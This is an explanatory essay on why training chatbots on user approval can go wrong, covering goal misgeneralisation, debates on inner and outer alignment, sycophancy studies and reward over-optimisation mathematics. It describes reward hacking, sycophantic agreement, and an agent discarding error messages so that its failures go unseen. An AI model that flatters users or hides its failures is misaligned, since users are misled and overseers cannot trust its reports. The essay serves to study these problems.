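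The difference matters more as models become more capable. A chatbot that pursues approval could find new ways to win it in situations unlike any in training, whereas one that follows a mix of learned habits is unlikely to come up with a competent new strategy. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misbehaviour of current systems is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

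### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but the agent could earn the same amount by learning to go right as by learning to get the coin.

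Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal during training but stop tracking it later. Neither condition guarantees the failure. The researchers expect models to favour proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that bring reward more often. Pleasing the user is an obvious candidate for a chatbot's proxy, since signs of pleasure can appear in the next message, while an improvement in the user's health may never appear in the conversation.

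Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They count a failure only if the model could still do the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise it is just incompetence. In one test, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten example dialogues about sums with two unknown variables. In each, the computer asked for the missing values and then gave the answer. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question, much as the phrase-copying chatbot sends every patient back to the doctor.

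InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting is harder to classify as an inner or outer failure. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" was rewarded as much as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". That would be an inner failure. But OpenAI had told its annotators to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, which would be an outer failure. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that some annotators had preferred such answers and others had not. If people who know that much about the training can't settle the question, an outsider is unlikely to settle it from a chatbot's replies alone.

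Training on average reward leaves room for such failures. Suppose rewards are correct and range from 0 to 1, and what users approve of differs from what benefits them in one conversation in a thousand. A chatbot that gets all of those conversations wrong lowers its average reward by at most 0.001, and a real training run could easily leave a gap that small. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that comes close to the highest possible average reward.

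The same paper shows that this failure cannot persist under training that comes close to minimising the largest *regret*, meaning the gap between the model's reward and the best achievable reward in the situation where that gap is widest. In experiments on small grid worlds, methods based on regret were less prone to the failure than ordinary training on varied levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

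Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun with a simpler remedy, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. But both remedies rely on a correct reward in the unusual cases. In CoinRun, the agent still earned 10 points for reaching the coin wherever it lay, whereas a drowsy patient may give a thumbs-up to the advice to stop. Adding more such conversations would then teach the chatbot to give that advice more reliably. With user feedback, a developer has to correct the reward in these cases before more varied training can fix the inner problem.

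Making the model more capable may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that when a system plans with a biased reward model, predicting the world better can make it more harmful, because it plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Turner's case against the distinction

Oddly, under the strict 2019 definition, the one of the four chatbots that pursues the reward model's score counts as inner aligned, because that score is the reward, while the one that pursues the patient's good counts as an inner failure. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that results like this show a fault in the distinction between inner and outer alignment.

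Turner (2022) explains in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward adjusts a model during training so that the computations behind rewarded behaviour become more likely to recur. If a chatbot earns a thumbs-up after checking whether it is dangerous to stop a medicine, the update may strengthen the tendency to check. It would strengthen a tendency to reason about thumbs-ups mainly if such reasoning had already helped to produce the reply. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanied high reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that aim at it above all else.

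Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues against the strategy that the two terms suggest. A developer following it would write a reward so accurate that maximising it is safe, then build a model whose only goal is to maximise it. Turner thinks nobody has found such a reward for any real-world task. A model with that goal would also look for errors in the scoring, so the developer would have to defend the reward against the model.

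As for the second half of the strategy, Turner points out that people don't live for the reward signals in their brains, and people are the only known source of human values. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for just lifting its front paws.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's first essay that a model which picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that simply tries to do the task, so training should come to favour it. Lukas Finnveden applied the point to human feedback, where a model can almost always score slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest. The objection is strong for user feedback, because the answers that please users in everyday conversations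 are not always good ones. Steven Byrnes replied that a small advantage in reward need not determine which policy training produces, since other features of training can favour one that earns slightly less. The KL penalty is plausibly one of these features, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

It is also uncertain how far Turner's argument applies to chatbots. Turner expected a model to acquire other motives before it started to reason about reward, but acknowledged not having analysed systems that begin as language models. A chatbot has usually been trained on a lot of text about ratings, approval and flattery before it receives any reward, so it may already reason about reward, and rewarding it could strengthen that reasoning. Turner later limited the essay to one family of methods, which includes those usually used for RLHF. *When is reward ever the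 optimization target* reports Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. A co-author of the 2019 paper replied that the paper had already distinguished between what training rewards and what a model pursues, and that its account of deceptive models would make no sense without that distinction. Hubinger has since conceded, in a remark Turner quotes, that the terms assume one particular way of building an aligned model, which is to find an aligned reward and then a model that optimises it.

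In an imagined dialogue, Turner also considers the defence that some rewards are harder to game than others, so a better one is worth having even if none is perfect. Turner replies that strong enough optimisation would still exploit the remaining flaws, but agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour than bad. For chatbots whose training stops early and penalises large changes, this second point matters more than the worry about extreme optimisation.

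It also means that a developer who trains on hearts has little reason to be reassured by Turner's view. If patients give hearts to "you know your body best", training strengthens whatever produced that sentence, whether or not the chatbot comes to pursue hearts.

### What remains without the distinction

A developer who stopped using both terms could still check whether the reward is higher for the reassuring answer to the drowsy patient than for the careful one. Doctors could compare the two answers without a theory of the model's goals. The developer could also test whether the chatbot gives sound advice when the user plainly wants something else, and when bad advice would harm other people.

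The chatbot's motives also matter, because no test covers every situation. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, now describes inner alignment as making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. This is close to what Turner wants, and it doesn't require the model to pursue its reward.

Hubinger now describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote that developers had not really met this problem yet, because people could still read a model's work and judge it. That may be true of an expert with time to spare, but a patient who asks whether to stop taking a medicine usually can't check the answer. When the patient's reaction is the reward, the overseer knows too little to judge the answer, even if the chatbot knows no more than a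 pharmacist.

Without the distinction between outer and inner alignment, nobody needs to decide whether a reward would be safe to maximise without limit, or which kind of failure InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting was. The advice was bad either way, but a developer who wants to fix it still has to know the cause. If annotators preferred the harmful answer, more examples rated the same way would make matters worse, so the developer has to change the instructions. If annotators seldom saw such requests, the instructions may be fine and the developer has to add the missing cases.

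## Does a user's approval show that the answer was good?

A developer who stops using users' reactions does not automatically get a better reward. InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting came from training on annotators' preferences, which are also only a proxy for whether an answer is good. An annotator who grades a reply to the drowsy epilepsy patient doesn't know how badly the drowsiness affects the patient's work and will never hear whether the advice helped.

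### The case for trusting users

Users know what they are trying to do. A job applicant knows which firm the letter is for, a programmer can run the code, and someone who asked for a two-line text message can see that they got six lines. Complaints should count for more, since people have little reason to complain about an answer that works.

Liu and colleagues found that few complaints were responses to a refusal. They sampled 1,000 replies that had drawn complaints, 1,000 that had drawn praise and 1,000 at random from each of their two collections of conversations. Refusals made up less than 3% of every group and were about as common among the praised replies as among the others. A complaint therefore usually points to something wrong with the answer, although Peng and colleagues showed that even a few hundred complaints about justified refusals can spoil a reward model.

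Many developers use another language model as the judge instead, but these judges can also miss errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty replies both with and without the user's complaint, then asked a stronger model which revision was better, without showing it the complaint. They looked at the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the fault. With planted errors, the judge preferred the repaired reply in 81% of cases when a small model had written the revisions, but in only 55% when a larger one had. With real complaints the figures were 54% and 34%, though these are less reliable because the automatic check for repairs agreed only weakly with human judgments.

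When the larger reviser judged the smaller one's work, it picked the repaired reply 88% of the time if it had been able to fix the same fault unaided, and 72% of the time if it had needed the complaint. A model judge is therefore more likely to miss the faults that a similar chatbot misses, which are the faults developers most need users to report.

All this evidence is about complaints, but users who rate conversations approve far more often than they complain. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, and 79.8% had a thumbs-up. Approval is harder to justify than a complaint because the user would have to know that the answer has no serious faults, whereas noticing one fault is enough to complain.

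### Approval of advice that may do harm

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude leave people less able to run their own lives. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell someone's values from a transcript, so they measured *disempowerment potential*, the features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely.

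The study covered 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out purely technical exchanges and users with malicious aims, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
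| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgement, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions to the chatbot, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but under 1% of those on software. These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the reported cases of severe reality distortion would be errors.

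The researchers applied the same scales to conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the 79.8% average on all three scales. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just due to more generous ratings from people who ask about relationships.

The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted what Claude told them or acted on it. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners or relatives, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval of such conversations was well below average, as it was where users seemed to have adopted value judgements that were not their own. The low approval is partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the researchers used to find these conversations.

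Approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In the main sample, these users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money, yet most went on believing. They had no reason to press the thumbs-down because they didn't know anything was wrong.

Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. But approval was higher than average, which suggests that replies of this kind did not put people off.

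A reward model with broader training did not correct for this in a test by Sharma and colleagues. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had a model invent 3,600 conversations in which a bad reply could lead the user astray, kept the 360 most likely to produce one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The reward model then chose the best reply from increasingly large sets of these. The share of disempowering replies it chose barely changed as the sets grew, so it neither strongly favoured such replies nor filtered them out.

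The study excluded malicious users, and with them people who approve of an answer *because* it helps them do harm. Some users in Liu and colleagues' two datasets, for example, praised a chatbot for breaking its safety rules. In both datasets, the messages whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than the rest.

### A taste for agreement

Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude left users with false beliefs, it most often did so through sycophancy, by enthusiastically confirming what they already thought. It seldom did so by inventing facts. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper with the same lead author, had described how models tend to give the answers people rate highly rather than the true ones. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 because of this fault.

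Much of the early research tested whether models agree with false factual claims, which users can check more easily than advice about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

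The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 804 and 801 participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight exchanges with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

Across the experiments, the sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.0 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale. They lowered people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both effects were smallest in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic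 one.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 0.5 to 0.9 points higher for quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants had a higher opinion of the supposed human, but the reply swayed them about as much either way.

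The live study doesn't prove that the flattered participants were wrong, because the Reddit verdicts covered only the four written disputes, and some people may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so they can't show how much an ordinary, mildly supportive reply would sway someone. But in the written disputes, Reddit readers had judged against the position that participants were asked to imagine, and participants still rated the reply that took their side higher. Even if the difference is only half a point, a reward model trained on such ratings will learn to rank the flattering reply first if the difference is consistent.

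### What the user cannot see

Even a user who dislikes flattery will approve of a bad answer if they can't see its faults. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with small Qwen3 language models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that learned every night from their own work that day. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated "lives", most 14 days long and a few lasting a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts the model would train on that night.

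In the first experiment, the model bought things in a simulated online shop for a user who always knew whether the purchase was right. The table shows its average score out of 100 on test purchases after 14 days under each of five arrangements.

| Who chose the attempts to train on | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| A program that knew the true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user, through a clear verdict that the program never misread | 41.6 |
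| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's comment | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The user never approved a failed attempt, but approved so few attempts that no run had more than seven to train on in two weeks. Three of those runs came close to the best score and two hardly improved. The models that judged themselves improved quickly for about a week, then lost most of their gains.

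Kongsilp then made the simulated user behave more realistically, including giving up politely, and used a separate small model to interpret the user's comments. One version of this small model misclassified remarks such as "thank you so much for trying to help me!" as praise. In three of the five runs with this version, the shopping model trained on such failures on the first night and then bought almost nothing.

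A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It wrongly counted 1.0% of the cases where users gave up or complained politely as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of its five runs stayed near the best score for two weeks. However, it accepted only about two attempts a day, and those runs had lost most of their gains by day 60.

Reading users' comments carefully does not help when the users are mistaken. In the last experiment, the model worked in customer service and had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer could not see. The reader understood the customers' comments correctly, but in about 80% of the conversations it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights and ended the conversation with "C'est parfait", although the model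 had failed to do it.

Before any training, the reader found approval after 30% of the failed airline conversations but only 6% of the successful ones. This may be because the right response to some requests was to refuse. If so, customers were more likely to thank the model when it broke the rules than when it followed them.

After 30 days of learning from customers' thanks, the larger model completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered the score, to 13%, so the hidden failures do not explain the whole fall. The difference between the two kinds of training was clearest on airline tasks, where the model ended at 35% with the true outcomes and 2% with the customers' thanks, though each figure is an average of only three runs.

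Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

The first night is a fairer test because the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that relied on a separate reader trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never trained on anything.

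These models were tiny and their users were simulated, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A large chatbot may therefore be much harder to ruin with a few bad examples, but its customers still wouldn't be able to see the database.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states the problem mathematically. Let *s* be what actually happened and *o* the part of it that a person observes. The person's belief, B(*s* | *o*), gives a probability to each course of events that could have produced *o*. If G(*s*) is how good a course of events really is for that person, they will value what they see at

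perceived value of *o* = Σ B(*s* | *o*) · G(*s*), summed over every *s* that fits *o*.

Training on the person's ratings raises this perceived value. It raises the real value G(*s*) only as far as their beliefs are accurate.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent that installs software can discard the error messages, so that the person sees an empty log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −10 and one without errors is worth 0. If the error is visible, the person gives −10. If the log is empty and the person thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden error, they give −1. More suspicion lowers the score, but the hidden failure still scores better than the visible one unless the person is certain of an error. The customers in Kongsilp's experiment were in a similar position, although nobody had tried to hide anything from them.

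### Who reacts, and when

Users who could judge an answer well may never rate it. Giving Claude a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is voluntary, and Sharma and colleagues expect users to do so mostly when a conversation went very well or very badly. The mix of people and topics also changes over time. The share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% to 83.7% between December 2024 and October 2025, but the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose over roughly the same period.

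The researchers can't say why. As models improved, users may have had fewer simple failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the remaining complaints. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss private troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A developer who trained on these ratings would be learning from a changing group of users without knowing how it had changed.

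Users also tend to rate answers before they know how well they worked. Someone who gets a draft message to an estranged brother can press the thumbs-up before sending it, and if it goes badly, they may never return to say so. The training data then includes only their approval, unless the developer asks again later.

Training on the feedback in conversation logs has produced mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that training a model to favor replies that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints could make it worse. They then had a stronger model rewrite replies based on the user's complaint and trained on the rewrites. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal.

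Don-Yehiya and colleagues object that much of the apparent noise comes from the model judges that researchers use to measure the benefit. Liu and colleagues' own results lend this some support. They used a reward model to compare chatbots' original replies with those given after a complaint. The model rated the later reply higher in 58% of cases when its input included the complaint, but in only 25% when it did not.

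The objection is a good reason to treat users' complaints as evidence, because an evaluator who doesn't know what the user wanted will undervalue an answer that provides it. It is a much weaker reason to rely on praise, because users who praise an answer seldom say what was good about it.

### Where users judge well

Users judge an answer well when they can see the result and check it quickly. They are also the best authority on their own tastes, so if someone finds a poem dull, no annotator can correct them. They judge badly when the fault is hidden in a database, won't appear for months, or can be noticed only with expert knowledge or the other side of a story.

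A developer can't tell from the topic alone whether a user is able to judge the answer. A programmer can see that the code runs but may miss a security flaw. The epilepsy patient can tell whether a reply dealt with the drowsiness, but not whether it is safe to stop the tablets. A thumbs-up applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show the developer which part the user could judge.

Annotators often do no better than users on the parts of an answer that users cannot judge. They can't see a customer's bookings unless the developer shows them, and when a user describes a quarrel, they too hear only one side. Replacing users with annotators helps mainly when users lack the time, expertise or distance from the outcome to judge well.

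### Is it paternalistic to discount approval?

Adults are entitled to want reassurance, or to let someone else decide. A developer that discounts their ratings for the sake of their "real" interests may be replacing their values with its own. Anthropic stresses that the users in its study had usually asked for such replies, with messages such as "what should I do?" and "write this for me".

One of Sharma and colleagues' own examples gives this criticism some support. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop and eat, take a short break, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable.

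The study's automatic grader classed the first reply as disempowering, while the reward model scored it higher than the other reply (0.838 against −0.139). The reward model's ranking seems the better judgment, because the first reply met the user's reasonable request. The researchers accept that deferring to a chatbot is not harmful in itself, and that high approval may reflect a lasting wish to defer.

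The charge is much weaker where users were wrong by their own standards. People who regretted sending a message that Claude wrote were judging by their own values, not Anthropic's. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their neighbours are plotting against them wants to know the truth, and an answer that confirms a delusion doesn't give them that. In a quarrel, the other person may also be owed an apology, and they have no say in the rating.

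Discounting a rating also takes less away from users than the charge implies. A chatbot can give a direct answer to someone who asks for one even if the developer doesn't train on that person's reaction. Training on the reaction changes how the chatbot answers everyone else, including people who would rather be told when they are wrong.

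## Why can more training on approval make answers worse?

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies higher than critical ones, but by less than one point. Even a preference that small can determine how a chatbot behaves, because training keeps shifting probability towards the higher-scoring reply until the developer stops it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

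*Over-optimisation* happens when a developer trains a chatbot so hard on a proxy for quality that its proxy score keeps rising while real quality falls. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how this usually looks: the reward keeps climbing, so training seems to be going well, but scores on separate tests peak and then decline. The chatbot may have learned to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

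### How a small preference becomes a habit

When a developer maximises the reward R minus a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(R(*x*, *y*) / β) / Z(*x*).

As before, π_ref is the starting model, and Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's replies flatter the user and 70% are frank, and that flattery scores 1.0 and frankness 0.8. The formula multiplies the 30:70 ratio of flattery to frankness by exp(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4 and flattery rises to 76% of replies. If β is 0.05, the factor is about 55 and flattery rises to 96%, so the chatbot almost stops giving frank replies even though users like them nearly as much as flattering ones.

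Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for how fast this happens. Let *g* be 1 for replies that have some trait and 0 for the rest. As the penalty weakens, 1/β grows, and the trait's share of replies changes at the rate

d(average of *g*) / d(1/β) = Cov(*g*, R) = average of *g* · R − (average of *g*) · (average of R),

with all averages taken over the current policy's replies. If a share *p* of replies flatter, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) · 0.2. It starts at 0.042, peaks at 0.05 when half the replies flatter, and then shrinks because there is little frankness left to replace.

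A trait can grow without causing approval. If flattering replies also tend to be longer, replies will get longer even if nobody cares about length. The rule also holds separately in each context, so a chatbot can learn to flatter only the users who reward flattery.

Retraining compounds the effect. If the developer starts a second round from the chatbot the first round produced, and measures the KL penalty from that chatbot, the two exponential factors multiply. Two rounds with β at 0.1 raise flattery to 96%, the same as one round with β at 0.05. A penalty within each round therefore doesn't limit the total change across rounds.

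### Why quality can rise before it falls

If frank replies are better, quality in this example falls from the start. Real training usually improves quality at first, because the starting model also makes mistakes that users dislike. Suppose that 30% of replies are off topic and the rest divide between flattery and frankness as before. Off-topic replies score 0 and have a quality of 0, frank replies score 0.8 and have a quality of 1, and flattering replies score 1.0 and have a quality of 0.5.

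| Penalty weight β | Off topic | Frank | Flattering | Average reward | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 49% | 21% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 15% | 56% | 29% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.33 | 3% | 54% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Under the covariance rule, frank replies become more common as long as their score of 0.8 is above the average reward. Once the off-topic replies are almost gone, the average rises above 0.8 and training starts to make frank replies less common too. A developer who looked only at the average reward would see it improve in every row.

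Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the results. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

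They did this in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by *best-of-n*, in which the chatbot writes *n* replies and the proxy picks one. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*),

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*).

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the methods. Roughly, *a* reflects how much the chatbot gains at first, and *b* reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Best-of-n peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and reinforcement learning at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 0.6 for four replies and 10 for 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000.

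Larger proxies and more data both raised gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty let the chatbot reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but not a higher gold score. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

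Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in real quality mainly to rules that hold in the reward model's training data but fail outside it, such as "longer answers are better". Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were real quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, real quality would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. If the noise varied as much as real quality, half of every gain in the proxy would be real.

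In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold model.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

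√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* fitted barely better than log *M*, but both fitted far better than *M* itself.

The formula implies that a developer should let *K* grow only about as fast as log *M*. Letting it grow faster adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula also implies that more data improves results slowly, since increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log *M* by only 1.4.

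### Mispredicted users and mistaken users

Let A(*x*, *y*) be the approval that users would really give a reply on average, and G(*x*, *y*) how good the reply really is. The error in the reward then has two parts:

R − G = (R − A) + (A − G).

The difference R − A is *prediction error*, where the reward model mispredicts what users would approve of. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces much reward hacking to this error, because reward models pick up features, such as length, that don't reflect what people prefer. The difference A − G is *user error*, where users approve of something that isn't good.

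More feedback of the same kind reduces only prediction error. It averages out random mistakes in the ratings, but it does not correct for a liking for flattery that most users share. In one test by Aouad and colleagues, random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, and the gain still grew with the amount of data much as it did without the noise.

Predicting approval more accurately can make user error more harmful. Suppose a reward model doesn't distinguish flattery from frankness and gives both the overall average score of 0.86. Training against it leaves flattery at 30%. With enough data, the model learns the true scores of 1.0 for flattery and 0.8 for frankness, and training with β at 0.1 raises flattery to 76%.

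Retraining the reward model on fresh replies has the same limit. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add *b* · *d* · log *k* to the final gold score. But they treat their gold model as correct by definition, so the estimate covers only the reward model's errors in predicting the gold score. They name this as the main limitation of their study.

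### When the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues examine one kind of user error, a preference for replies that agree with a false belief. They show that training makes such agreement more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average of exp(R/β) than its correcting ones, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the penalty is strong, agreement usually becomes more common when agreeing replies have the higher average reward. If the penalty is weak, a few replies with extreme rewards can determine whether it does.

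The gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies comes from raters' comparisons of the two. In the standard reward model with unlimited data, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating a gap in its favour, because a few agreeing replies that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many that raters narrowly prefer. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute does not prevent a gap in favour of agreement if raters prefer whichever reply supports the person asking.

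The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies after being told to agree with the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. The replies written to agree had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

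The researchers then applied best-of-*n* to another chatbot. As *n* grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement earned a higher reward and decreased on the others. This supports the theory, though the instruction to agree may also have made replies more encouraging, and the reward models may have given higher scores for that tone. On most questions correction earned the higher reward, so the overall effect of training depends on what users ask.

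Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. If *m*₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies and *m*₀ is the average over its correcting ones, then

λ = β · log(*m*₁ / *m*₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the flattery example λ is 0.2, which cancels the difference in scores and leaves flattery at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement with false beliefs, this one is closest to the policy that training would otherwise produce.

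The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement that a reply only implies, and training may favor replies that the detector misjudges. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with this penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. User feedback nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. If they are right, replacing annotators with users would worsen sycophancy even if both groups were equally careful, but nobody has yet tested this in their framework.

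### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely to contain errors in the reward if those errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Enormous errors are then rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to contain them.

Suppose one reply in a million contains a strange phrase that the reward model wrongly scores at 10,000. If the chatbot starts using that phrase in one reply in a thousand, its average reward rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The other 999 replies stay the same. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policy can always raise the average reward to any level with almost no KL divergence and without improving the answers.

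If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of real quality, weakening the penalty raises real quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit and isn't heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but using the best one in 1% of replies would have produced a KL divergence of more than 13 and only a tiny gain in reward.

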